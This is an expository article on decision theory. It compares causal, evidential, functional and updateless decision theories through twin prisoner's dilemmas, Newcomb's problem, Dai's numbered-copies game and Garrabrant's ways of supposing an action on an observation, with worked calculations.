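# What information a decision procedure may use when its choices are logically linked to another computation

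## Decision procedures, observations and logical links

Decision theory studies how to choose among options when their results are uncertain. It usually considers a chooser whose act changes the world, and who therefore asks what each act would bring about. In a smaller class of problems, a similar computation is working on a similar problem elsewhere, so the act also carries information about a choice that the chooser cannot causally influence. The chooser in such problems can be described as a *decision procedure*, a rule or program that takes in observations and returns an action. A person can count as one to the extent that somebody else could reproduce or predict the person's reasoning.

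### Two copies of one program

Suppose that two copies of one program sit in separate rooms, with no channel between them. Each must either cooperate or defect, once. Each cares only about its own payoff, and each knows that the other is a copy. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, a stock example of game theory:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
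| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Each number is the payoff to the copy whose choice is on the left. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. A copy that follows CDT starts with some probability q that its twin will cooperate. Its choice has no causal effect on the twin, so it keeps q fixed while it compares its options. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more whatever q is. Both copies run this calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

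*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on performing it. A copy that follows EDT asks how likely its twin is to cooperate given that it cooperates itself, and how likely given that it defects. For exact copies in identical situations, these probabilities are 1 and 0, so cooperating has an expected utility of 2 and defecting 1. If the two choices agree only with probability r, cooperating has an expected utility of 2r and defecting 3 − 2r, so the copy still cooperates whenever r exceeds three quarters.

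EDT evaluates acts using an evidential reading of the word "if", and CDT uses a counterfactual one. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. Anyone who knows that Kennedy died of gunshot wounds will accept the evidential statement "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did." The counterfactual statement "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is much easier to doubt, because it is a claim about how events would have gone.

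According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a psychological twin is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't help cause it, and a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them. In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls defecting against a perfect deterministic copy "totally crazy". He objects partly to how causal decision theory (CDT) calculates the value of each option. If the probability that the twin cooperates is q = 0.01, CDT values cooperation at 0.02, but a copy that did cooperate would find that its twin had too, and would receive 2. On this view, CDT compares options by payoffs that nobody should expect. A causal theorist can answer that the comparison isn't meant to predict payoffs, and that defecting still yields 1 more when the twin's choice is held fixed.

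*Functional decision theory* (FDT) also leads to cooperation, but by different reasoning. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the function it computes, everywhere that function is computed. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a copy reasoning that its twin is following the same reasoning, so the only open question is whether that reasoning should end with both cooperating or both defecting. Like CDT, FDT supposes one change and traces what follows, but the change is to the program's output rather than to one agent's physical action.

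*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, is a family of theories that pick the output or policy that is best according to the prior, counting every instance of the procedure. ("Prior" and "policy" are explained below.) UDT also recommends cooperation in the copies' game, where there is nothing to observe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work on FDT, described FDT in *New paper* (2017) as a generalization of Dai's theory, and acknowledged that people now use the name "UDT" for many ideas, including several formal versions. The standing of these theories is disputed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a long-running gap between the online rationality community, where many take the theory very seriously, and academic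 decision theorists, who do not.

### Newcomb's problem

The linked party can also be a predictor. Robert Nozick published an example in 1969 and named it Newcomb's problem, after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, she is right 99% of the time.

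CDT recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000 however likely the opaque box is to be full. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. Given that choice, the box contains the million with probability 0.99, for an expected value of $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of $11,000. FDT reaches the same figures and the same choice as EDT, but it does so because the predictor has an accurate model of your decision function, so supposing that the function gives a different output means supposing a different prediction too.

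Newcomb's problem closely resembles the copies' game. Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, observed that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reports José Luis Bermúdez's objection that a player in a prisoner's dilemma by definition has no knowledge of the other's choice, whereas Newcomb's problem depends on a known correlation between act and prediction. This objection has little force against the game above, because each program knows by stipulation that it faces its own copy, so the objection shows at most that the game should not be called a prisoner's dilemma.

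### What a logical link is

A *logical link* is a relation between the outputs of two computations that holds because of what they compute, not because one affects the other. The *linked computation* is the copy, predictor or similar reasoner whose output is linked to the decision procedure's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a sketch of the theory that preceded FDT, illustrates a logical link with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you learn that the display on Mars shows 56,088, you can conclude that the one on Venus shows the same, before any light could pass between the planets. Two envelopes with matching letters, posted from Earth, would allow the same inference, and their common origin would explain it. But a common origin does not explain why you could still make the inference about the calculators even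 if you already knew the exact physical starting state of both. By the standard rules for causal graphs (diagrams of what causes what), once you know everything upstream of two events, learning about one should give you no further information about the other. Yet you can still learn what the Venus display shows from the one on Mars, as long as you have not worked out the product yourself. Your uncertainty about the product is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but that you have not yet worked out.

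Causal influence differs from a logical link, though both can be present at once. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows. What she writes depends on the result of the calculation because the display causes her to write it. Their term "subjunctive dependence" covers both the scribe and the distant calculator, so it is broader than "logical link" as defined here. Neither term covers mere statistical correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, buying a green one for Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

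A correlation can also have a causal explanation without involving a logical link. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people fond of smoking and also causes cancer, while smoking is harmless. Simple versions of EDT advise against smoking because it is evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both advise smoking because the lesion involves no model of the smoker's deliberation, and deciding differently would not change whether the smoker has it.

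Ellery Eells replied on behalf of EDT by appealing to what the chooser already knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already knows the common cause of her choice and the prediction. That knowledge "screens off" the choice, meaning that the choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Eells concluded that EDT, properly applied, recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. What a choice implies about another party can therefore depend on what the chooser knows when making it. *When to take one box, when to take two* reports that Arif Ahmed rejects an objection of this kind for the prisoner's dilemma. He argues that before deciding, a player must treat either decision as a sign of her partner's, because either would indicate a common process of reasoning that ends in it. The calculator example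 supports Ahmed, at least for copies, because a program could know its own code and starting state completely and still not know its output until it had finished computing.

Logical links vary in strength. The more likely a calculator is to malfunction or a predictor is to err, the weaker the inference from one output to the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the case of identical copies to agents that share only some subroutines. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) more abstractly represents each linked party by a function that takes the agent's way of choosing as input and returns the party's way of choosing. When the function returns its input unchanged, the party is in effect a copy of the agent.

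### Updating and policies

So far the copies have had nothing to look at. To see what changes when they do, one needs the standard account of learning from evidence. *Updating* means replacing prior probabilities, those held before an observation, by probabilities conditional on what was observed. Suppose that one urn contains three red balls and one blue, another contains one red and three blue, and a fair coin decides which of them to use. The prior probability of the mostly red urn is 1/2. You draw a ball and it is red. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the chance of red from that urn, and divides by the overall chance of red:

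P(mostly red urn | red ball) = (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4.

Now suppose each of the two copies draws one ball from the urn before choosing, looks at it in its own room, and puts it back before the next draw. The payoffs are unchanged. The colour of the ball is a *private observation*, meaning that one decision procedure has observed it and the linked computation has not. If both copies had watched a single draw, the observation would have been shared and their inputs would have remained identical. With separate draws, a copy that draws red can update about both the urn and its twin. The probability that the twin's ball is also red rises from 1/2 to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8.

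A program that acts on observations needs a *policy*, a complete mapping from possible observations to actions. The four policies here are to always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only on red, or cooperate only on blue. Both copies run the same program, so they follow the same policy even when their acts differ. One can judge the policies *ex ante*, before any observation is made. The two draws match with probability 5/8. Always cooperating is then worth 2 to each copy, always defecting is worth 1, and each of the two policies that depend on color is worth 1.5.

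Defenders of CDT are largely untroubled that a judgement made in advance can differ from one made at the moment of choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction, and still maintain that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

The urn game produces a small disagreement of the same sort. Before the draw, the two mixed policies tie. To a copy that has drawn red and updated, "cooperate only on blue" is worth 1.75, because the copy gets to defect and has a 3/8 chance of meeting a cooperator, while "cooperate only on red" is worth 1.25. A copy that has drawn blue ranks them the other way round. Two runs of one program therefore value the same policies differently solely because they drew different colours. The disagreement doesn't affect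 which policy they choose here, since always cooperating still beats both.

### The question about private observations

A copy holds a red ball and is considering whether to cooperate. In the original game, its cooperating would imply that its twin also cooperates, since the same program given the same input returns the same output. Here, the twin holds a blue ball with probability 3/8, and the program may respond differently to blue, so the copy's cooperating no longer guarantees that its twin cooperates.

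In *Can you control the past?* Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that two copies' choices will stay strongly correlated if one wears a blue hat and the other a red one. He is less sure about a light that signals to only one copy that its twin has already chosen, because seeing the light might change how that copy reasons. He leaves open whether cooperating after seeing the light is still evidence that the twin cooperated without seeing it.

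When a copy has seen something that its twin has not, may it use that observation to work out what its own choice implies about the twin? A copy that does so first revises its probabilities for the urn and for the twin's ball, then compares its options. An *updateless* copy uses the prior probabilities to find the best policy, then does what that policy prescribes for red, so its action can still depend on what it saw. It can still treat the two draws as related, because the prior already includes the 5/8 chance that they match.

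In much of the literature, the issue is whether a decision procedure should "condition on" its observations. The phrase has two meanings. It can mean letting the action depend on the observation, as a policy does when it prescribes different actions for red and blue. It can also mean updating one's beliefs on the observation before comparing the options. When MIRI wrote that Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory "made the mistake of conditioning on observations", the mistake was updating. FDT, which MIRI offered as the successor, still allows a program to act differently on red and blue.

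## An observation as input to a policy and as evidence about the world

An observation can serve as input to a policy, as evidence for comparing options, or both. For example, suppose a room has a red button and a blue button, and a fair coin decides which one pays $10. A light then shows the color of the paying button, but one time in five it malfunctions and shows the other color. If the light is red, a procedure that updates on it raises its probability that the red button pays from 1/2 to 4/5. Pressing red then has an expected value of $8 and pressing blue $2, so the procedure presses red.

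An updateless procedure uses the prior to compare four policies. Pressing the button that matches the light is worth $8, always pressing red is worth $5, always pressing blue is worth $5, and pressing the button that doesn't match is worth $2. The procedure adopts the matching policy, so it presses red when the light is red. The light's reliability also affects this calculation, because the prior covers the coin and the light together.

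Both procedures respond to the light in the same way. A procedure that ignored it could do no better than $5. A procedure can therefore exclude an observation in the updateless sense and still respond to it.

The difference is easy to see in the formulas that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give for three decision theories. In slightly simplified notation, each theory maximizes one of these quantities:

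- CDT: E[U | do(action = a), observation = x]
- EDT: E[U | action = a, observation = x]
- FDT: E[U | do(policy = f)]

E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever is to the right of the bar, and "do" means setting something from outside rather than learning its value. In CDT and EDT, the observation x is to the right of the bar. In FDT, x isn't in the expression, and the agent uses it only afterwards, to find the action f(x). MacDermott and colleagues define updatelessness as not conditioning on what the agent has observed. By that definition, a procedure that maximized E[U | do(policy = f), observation = x] would not be updateless, even though it would choose a whole policy.

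Updatelessness also does not depend on any particular account of logical links. MacDermott and colleagues separate it from FDT's other distinctive feature, its treatment of copies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) likewise treats policy selection and the theory of logical counterfactuals as separate insights.

### Dai's theory of 2009

Wei Dai presented the original version of updateless decision theory, now known as UDT1, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S. The algorithm has a bit string X, which contains all of its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. Answering "Run S" doesn't settle what to return, because the question is what S should be.

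Dai compares outputs by asking what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y. The choice of Y also has consequences for programs logically linked to S in other ways, such as by calling a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. This approach treats the physical universe as one more program that contains S.

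The algorithm has a utility function that assigns a number to each combination of *execution histories* for a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, where a program's execution history is a record of everything that happens when it runs. The algorithm can't work out every consequence of its output, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the possible histories under each candidate output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai acknowledges that how to build a mathematical intuition was an open problem.

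The algorithm uses X, without updating on it, to find the places where its output will matter, namely the calls to S with that input and anything linked to them. Some programs on its list may contain no such place. Dai notes that because these programs run the same way whatever the algorithm returns, it can leave them out of the comparison without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others.

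He then gives an example in which this reproduces Bayesian reasoning. A program draws balls without replacement from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw, it calls S with the colors drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. The score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability S gave to the color that came up. S chooses its probabilities to maximize its average total score over all possible orders of the balls.

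Consider the call in which the history is a single red ball. Half of the possible orders begin with red. The next ball is also red in 4/9 of those, and white in 5/9. If S returns p on this history, the answer therefore contributes

1/2 × [4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)]

to the average score, and this is greatest when p = 4/9. A Bayesian who saw the red ball and updated would give the same answer, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. In the sample run that Dai prints, S returns 0.5 before the first draw and 0.444 after a red one. S never ruled out the orders that begin with white. They had no influence on p because S is never called with the history "red" in any of them.

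### The numbered copies

In 2010 Dai found a simple game in which UDT1 fails. *Functional Side Effects*, a later blog post about his theory, restates the game. Somebody copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy reads its own number and must choose between A and B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same letter.

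Copy 1 runs S on the input 1, so under UDT1 it computes what would follow if S(1) were A. The payoff depends on S(2), so the copy must also determine what S(1) = A implies about S(2).

Suppose the outputs match, so that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. The letters are interchangeable, so S(1) = B must also imply S(2) = B. Both options are then worth $0, and copy 1 has no reason to prefer either. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it chooses A. Copy 2 does the same, and neither gets anything.

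Suppose instead that the outputs are opposite, so that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B and S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options are now worth $10, so Copy 1 is again indifferent and chooses A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way from its own number and also chooses A. They both get nothing, although each expected $10.

Any reasoning that treats the two letters alike ends in a tie, and a fixed tie-breaking rule then makes both copies choose the same letter. Separate coin flips would do better but would still fail half the time.

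UDT1 can win if its mathematical intuition treats the letters differently. If copy 1 is sure that S(2) is B whatever it does itself, it will choose A. If copy 2 is sure that S(1) is A, it will choose B. Both beliefs turn out true, and both copies get $10. The reverse pair of beliefs would have worked equally well, so a programmer who builds either pair into S has in effect already decided which copy should choose which letter.

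The theory of team decisions, which deals with people who share a goal but have different information, makes a related distinction. A team's strategy is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the result by changing only their own part of it. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) states that a team's best strategy always has this property, but worse strategies can have it too. In a version of the game where each copy gets $10 if both choose B, $5 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise, "A for both" is person-by-person optimal because a copy that switched alone would lose $5 for each of them. But "A for both" earns half as much as "B for both". One remedy in the team literature is to take the position of a designer who chooses the whole team's strategy before anybody acts.

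### Choosing the mapping first

Dai's remedy was similar. In his revised theory, UDT1.1, the algorithm receives its input and puts it aside. It goes through every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement, works out the consequences of each, and selects the best one. Only then does it apply that mapping to its input. In the game with numbered copies there are four mappings:

| Mapping | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
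|---|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | A | A | $0 |
| **f₂** | B | B | $0 |
| **f₃** | A | B | $10 |
| **f₄** | B | A | $10 |

f₃ and f₄ are still tied, but the tie no longer does any harm. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way, say by taking whichever mapping comes first in the list, and both select f₃. Copy 1 looks up its number and returns A, and copy 2 looks up its number and returns B, so they win. Breaking ties in the same way made the copies lose under UDT1 because the tie there was between letters rather than mappings.

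McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. The expected utility of a mapping f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over every E in the set **E**.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is a mapping that gives an output for every possible input. It comes from a set of mappings that the algorithm might, for all it knows, be implementing.
- E is a sequence ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ with one execution history for each program that the algorithm cares about, and **E** is the set of all such sequences.
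- M(f, E) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. For any one f, these probabilities add up to 1.
- U(E) is the utility of the programs' running in that way.

The algorithm calculates EU(f) for every available f, selects the mapping f* with the highest value, and returns f*(X) when its input is X. The input X doesn't appear in the formula for EU(f), so, as McAllister points out, an algorithm that remembers f* never needs to calculate an expected utility again. In UDT1 the corresponding probability is M(X, Y, E), the chance that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. UDT1 thus considers one action on one input at a time and relies on the mathematical intuition to determine what would happen on the others.

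In the numbered-copies game, the only program is the game itself. If the algorithm implements f₃, the history in which copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B has probability 1. With U as the total winnings, EU(f₃) and EU(f₄) are both 20, and EU(f₁) and EU(f₂) are both 0.

*Functional Side Effects* objects that UDT1.1 makes copy 1 behave as if it had complete control over S(2), which may be fair in this game but wouldn't be in general. In the discussion below the post, a commenter replies that the algorithm evaluates only what would happen throughout the world if it implemented a given mapping, which includes more than what it controls. McAllister's formula supports the reply, because M(f, E) is a probability and can allow for an imperfect link. If copy 2 has a fault that switches its letter one time in ten, f₃ is worth $9 to each copy and f₁ is worth $1, and the algorithm still selects f₃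 or f₄. The objection is stronger when the other party runs different code, because someone must then specify M.

A more practical difficulty is the number of mappings, which is *a*ᵏ for *k* possible inputs and *a* possible outputs. A program that receives ten binary signals has 1,024 possible inputs, so even with only two possible outputs it has 2¹⁰²⁴ mappings to compare, a number with more than 300 digits.

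### When updating gives the same answer

This distinction makes no difference in most problems. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* states that choosing policies and updating yield identical policies in "normal problems" but can yield different ones in some problems that resemble Newcomb's. A short derivation shows what conditions a problem must meet to be normal.

Let x be an observation and let s be the state of everything else that matters, such as which button pays. In the most general case, the policy f could affect both how likely x and s are and what the payoff is, so its expected utility from before the observation is

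EU(f) = Σₓ Σₛ P(x, s | f) u(s, x, f).

Here P(x, s | f) is the probability of x and s together if the procedure follows f, and u(s, x, f) is the resulting payoff. Now make two assumptions:

- **Fixed probabilities.** The policy has no effect on how likely the observations and states are, so P(x, s | f) is simply P(x, s).
- **Local payoffs.** After observing x, the payoff depends on the policy only through the action it prescribes for x, so u(s, x, f) is u(s, x, f(x)).

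By the definition of conditional probability, P(x, s) = P(x) P(s | x). Substituting this gives

EU(f) = Σₓ P(x) × [Σₛ P(s | x) u(s, x, f(x))].

The expected utility has split into one term for each observation, and the action f(x) appears only in the term for x. A policy can combine any action after one observation with any action after another, so the best policy maximizes each term separately. The factor P(x) doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The expression in square brackets is the action's expected utility under P(s | x), the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the observation x. The best policy therefore prescribes, after each observation, the action that an updating procedure would choose.

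In the room with the two buttons, the matching policy is worth 1/2 × $8 for the red light plus 1/2 × $8 for the blue one. The $8 in each term is what the updating procedure calculated after seeing the light. When the terms can be evaluated separately like this, updating also saves a lot of computation. The program with 1,024 inputs and two outputs would need only two evaluations for each input it actually received.

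Economists use the same result to justify updating. Hanany and Klibanoff define *dynamic consistency* as the requirement that updated preferences agree with the choices one would have made in advance for each contingency. They describe it as the main justification for Bayesian updating under expected utility. That justification does not apply in a problem where updating leads someone to depart from the plan made in advance. Somebody who still wants to update there needs a different reason, such as that a chooser should use the most accurate beliefs available.

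A logical link between runs with different observations breaks the assumption that payoffs are local. In the numbered-copies game, copy 1's payoff depends on S(2) as well as S(1). The terms for observations "1" and "2" therefore each contain both outputs, so neither output can be chosen well without considering the other.

The copies in Dai's game win because they compare whole mappings instead of single outputs. A copy could read its number, update on it, and then compare the four mappings. Each mapping gives both copies the same payoff, so updating wouldn't change what the mappings are worth, and the copy would still choose f₃ or f₄ and win. The game therefore doesn't show that updating itself does any harm.

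A change to the payoffs separates the two. Keep the numbers, and let a fair coin decide which copy gets which. The copies now play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 3 and its twin 0, and each again cares only about its own payoff. The mappings then have these values:

| Mapping | Before reading the number | After reading 1 | After reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
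| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Defect only on 1** | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect only on 2** | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

A copy that uses the prior to compare the mappings chooses to cooperate always, and gets 2. If the copies first update on their numbers, the one that sees 1 chooses "defect only on 1", because that is worth 3 to it, and the one that sees 2 likewise chooses "defect only on 2". Both then defect, and each gets 1. The copies consider the same four mappings in both cases, so the loss comes entirely from updating.

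The copies that updated also made a false prediction. Copy 1 valued its mapping at 3 because it assumed copy 2 would follow the same mapping, but copy 2 had read a different number and selected a different mapping. Someone who favors updating could answer that copy 1 should have foreseen this. If it had reasoned that the two runs are in mirror-image situations, so that copy 2 would do on input 2 whatever copy 1 did on input 1, it would have cooperated. That answer works here, but it relies on a link between outputs on different inputs, and assuming such a link gave the copies no reason to choose either letter in the $10 game.

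The assumption of local payoffs still holds under a logical link if both copies have made the same observation. If both see the same red light, both output f(red), and no other output affects the payoff. The expected utility still splits into one term per observation, so a procedure can update on the light without loss, as long as it treats its twin's output as changing with its own. The difficulty therefore arises with private observations. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* describes a method that also separates shared from private information. In this method, an imagined coordinator has only the information that the team shares, and gives each member a rule for turning their private history into a decision.

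Predictors can break either the assumption that payoffs are local or the assumption that probabilities are fixed. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor rewards you after one result of a coin toss for what you would have done after the other, so payoffs are not local. If a predictor decides what to show you by forecasting how you would respond to it, the probabilities of your observations depend on your policy.

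### Whether a copy can set its number aside

UDT1.1 requires the copy to choose a mapping as if it didn't know its number. The objection to this in the discussion of *Functional Side Effects* is that the agent "has already seen the 1" and can therefore choose only its output on 1. The problem is more serious in Dai's original version, because the copy learns its number before it learns the rules of the game.

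The reply is that a program can receive an input without processing it. It could store the number in external memory, choose its mapping, and only then retrieve the number and look up the output. The program does this simply by running, without an earlier promise to follow the mapping or anything that forces it to comply.

The critic grants that one irrelevant digit is easy to ignore, but asks what should happen if reading the number changes what the copy wants. Suppose copy 1 will be terminated if the letters match, and copy 2 if they differ. Each then has reason to outwit the other, and the critic would choose at random to avoid being exploited. The commenter answers that a copy which expects its preferences to change has all the more reason to choose before it looks, because its later self may work against what it wants now. That is a good reason for a copy that hasn't yet read its number,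 but a much weaker one for a copy that has read it and now has only its new preferences to go by.

The reply about external memory is also stronger than UDT1.1 needs. Since X doesn't appear in the formula for EU(f), a person who knows that she is number 1 can still use the prior to calculate that f₃ is worth $10 to each copy, without having to forget her number. In the $10 game she has good reason to act on the result. In the prisoner's dilemma with numbers she can also calculate that always cooperating is best under the prior, but she knows that she is the copy who would gain from "defect only on 1". She may therefore doubt whether a ranking from before she knew her number should still govern her choice.

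The two sides eventually agreed to define the input as all the information that the agent hasn't yet received or processed. Everything else it knows counts as part of its source code, where it may affect the agent's probabilities and utilities. This makes the theory's recommendations depend on where a fact is stored. When the experimenter gives each copy its number as an input, UDT1.1 compares options without updating its prior on the number. But if the experimenter writes the number into each copy's code before it runs, the copy compares its options using a prior that already includes the number.

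## Supposing an action on an observation without learning the observation

UDT1 compares actions on the one input the agent has received, so it must evaluate "I do a when I see o" without assuming that o occurs. An updating EDT agent conditions its prior on both the observation o and the action a. An agent that won't update on o can't do this, because it would raise the probability of o to 1. Conditioning on the action alone doesn't work either. In the room with the two buttons, "I press red" can also be true when the light is blue, so supposing it is different from supposing "I press red when the light is red".

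The agent wants to suppose that the probability of a, given o, is 1. That supposition describes a whole probability distribution rather than a set of outcomes, so Bayes' rule doesn't directly apply.

### Garrabrant's three candidates

Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, looks for a new distribution Q that makes a certain given o and otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior P. He measures closeness by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

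D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), summed over all outcomes i.

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and large when something likely under P has very little probability under Q. It isn't symmetric, because D(Q‖P) averages using Q's probabilities instead of P's.

D(P‖Q) is infinite if Q rules out an outcome that P allows. Any Q that makes a certain after o does exactly that, because it rules out seeing o and doing something else. To minimize D(P‖Q), one must therefore almost rule the outcome out and then take a limit, and the answer depends on which quantity one moves to its limit. This leaves three candidates, which the labels here describe by their method:

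| Candidate | Minimize | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct minimum** | D(Q‖P) | Q(a given o) = 1 |
| **Conditional limit** | D(P‖Q) | Q(a given o) = t, as t approaches 1 |
| **Joint limit** | D(P‖Q) | Q(o and not a) = t, as t approaches 0 |

All three agree with Bayes' rule when the agent conditions on an ordinary event, so the usual theory of updating doesn't decide between them.

Garrabrant tests them on two observations and two actions, all independent and equally likely. The agent supposes that it does a₁ when it sees o₁:

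| | o₁, a₁ | o₁, a₂ | o₂, a₁ | o₂, a₂ | Probability of o₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Direct minimum** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Conditional limit** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Joint limit** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The direct minimum and the joint limit both remove the outcome "o₁, a₂" and divide its probability of 1/4 equally among the other three outcomes. Two of those contain o₂, so o₂ becomes more probable. The conditional limit moves the whole 1/4 to "o₁, a₁". D(P‖Q) is the sum of two terms, one comparing the probabilities of the observations and the other comparing the probabilities of the actions given each observation. Fixing Q(a₁ given o₁) constrains only the second term, so Q can match the prior exactly on the observations.

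Garrabrant prefers the conditional limit because a choice of action shouldn't change the probability of o₁ here. He also thinks the direct minimum measures the divergence in the wrong direction, because one usually varies the second distribution and keeps the first fixed. He interprets the joint limit as conditioning on the material conditional "if o₁, then a₁", which is true whenever o₁ doesn't occur. Learning that this conditional is true is evidence against o₁, because it can be false only when o₁ occurs.

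The shift in probability can produce bad choices. Suppose that o₂ pays $10 whatever the agent does, while after o₁ the action a₁ pays $2 and a₂ pays $1. The observations are equally likely, and the agent starts out 90% confident that it would do a₁ after o₁. Under the joint limit, the agent values a₁ at about $6.21 and a₂ at about $9.18, so it picks the action that pays less. This happens because supposing the unlikely action a₂ removes most of the cases in which o₁ occurs, which makes o₂ and its $10 payoff more probable. Under the conditional limit, the values are $6 for a₁ and $5.50 for a₂, and the agent correctly picks a₁.

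### When the action should change the observation

The conditional limit has the opposite fault. It never lets the agent's choice change the probability of its observation, even in a problem where the choice should. One can see the consequence by writing out the expected utility under Q, which is

P(o) E[U | o, a] + Σ P(o′) E[U | o′], summed over the observations o′ other than o.

The action a appears only in E[U | o, a], which is also the quantity an EDT agent maximizes after updating on o. With a single agent, the conditional limit therefore leaves the prior probability of o unchanged but still selects the same action as updating would.

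Suppose a predictor shows o₁ with probability 0.9 to agents it expects to do a₁ on seeing it, and with probability 0.1 to everyone else. Seeing o₁ brings $10, and doing a₁ after it costs $1. An agent that does a₁ gets $9 with probability 0.9, or $8.10 on average. One that does a₂ gets $10 with probability 0.1, or $1 on average. If the agent initially thinks its two actions are equally likely, its prior probability for o₁ is 1/2, and the conditional limit leaves it at 1/2 whichever action the agent supposes. The agent therefore values a₁ at $4.50 and a₂ at $5, and picks a₂. Garrabrant gives the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes, as a case where this matters.

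He suggests a possible repair in which the agent treats the predictor's model of it as a second instance, with its own observation and action, and conditions on the conditional for both instances at once. What the model does on o₁ can then change the probability that the real agent sees o₁. But he finds this unsatisfying, because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are.

### FDT's intervention on one output

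FDT handles the same supposition by intervening on the function that the agent computes. Yudkowsky and Soares give this rule for an agent that has observed x:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

V is the utility of the outcome, P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of dependencies, including dependencies on the outputs of mathematical functions. Inside the "do", FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model for the function's output on input x. In the predictor example, the forecast depends on the variable for input o₁. Setting that variable to a₁ therefore raises the probability of o₁ to 0.9, setting it to a₂ lowers the probability to 0.1, and the agent picks a₁.

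FDT uses the observation x only to identify which variable to change, and doesn't condition on x. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT responds to an observation "by changing which node it intervenes upon".

Other parts of the paper are less clear. Its general definition of expected utility, which covers CDT, EDT and FDT, includes x among the inputs to the probabilities. The blog post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* cites this as a reason to doubt whether FDT is fully updateless. In the transparent Newcomb calculation, the paper also gives a formula with the extra condition that the box is full, although the sum below it gives weight to cases where the box is empty.

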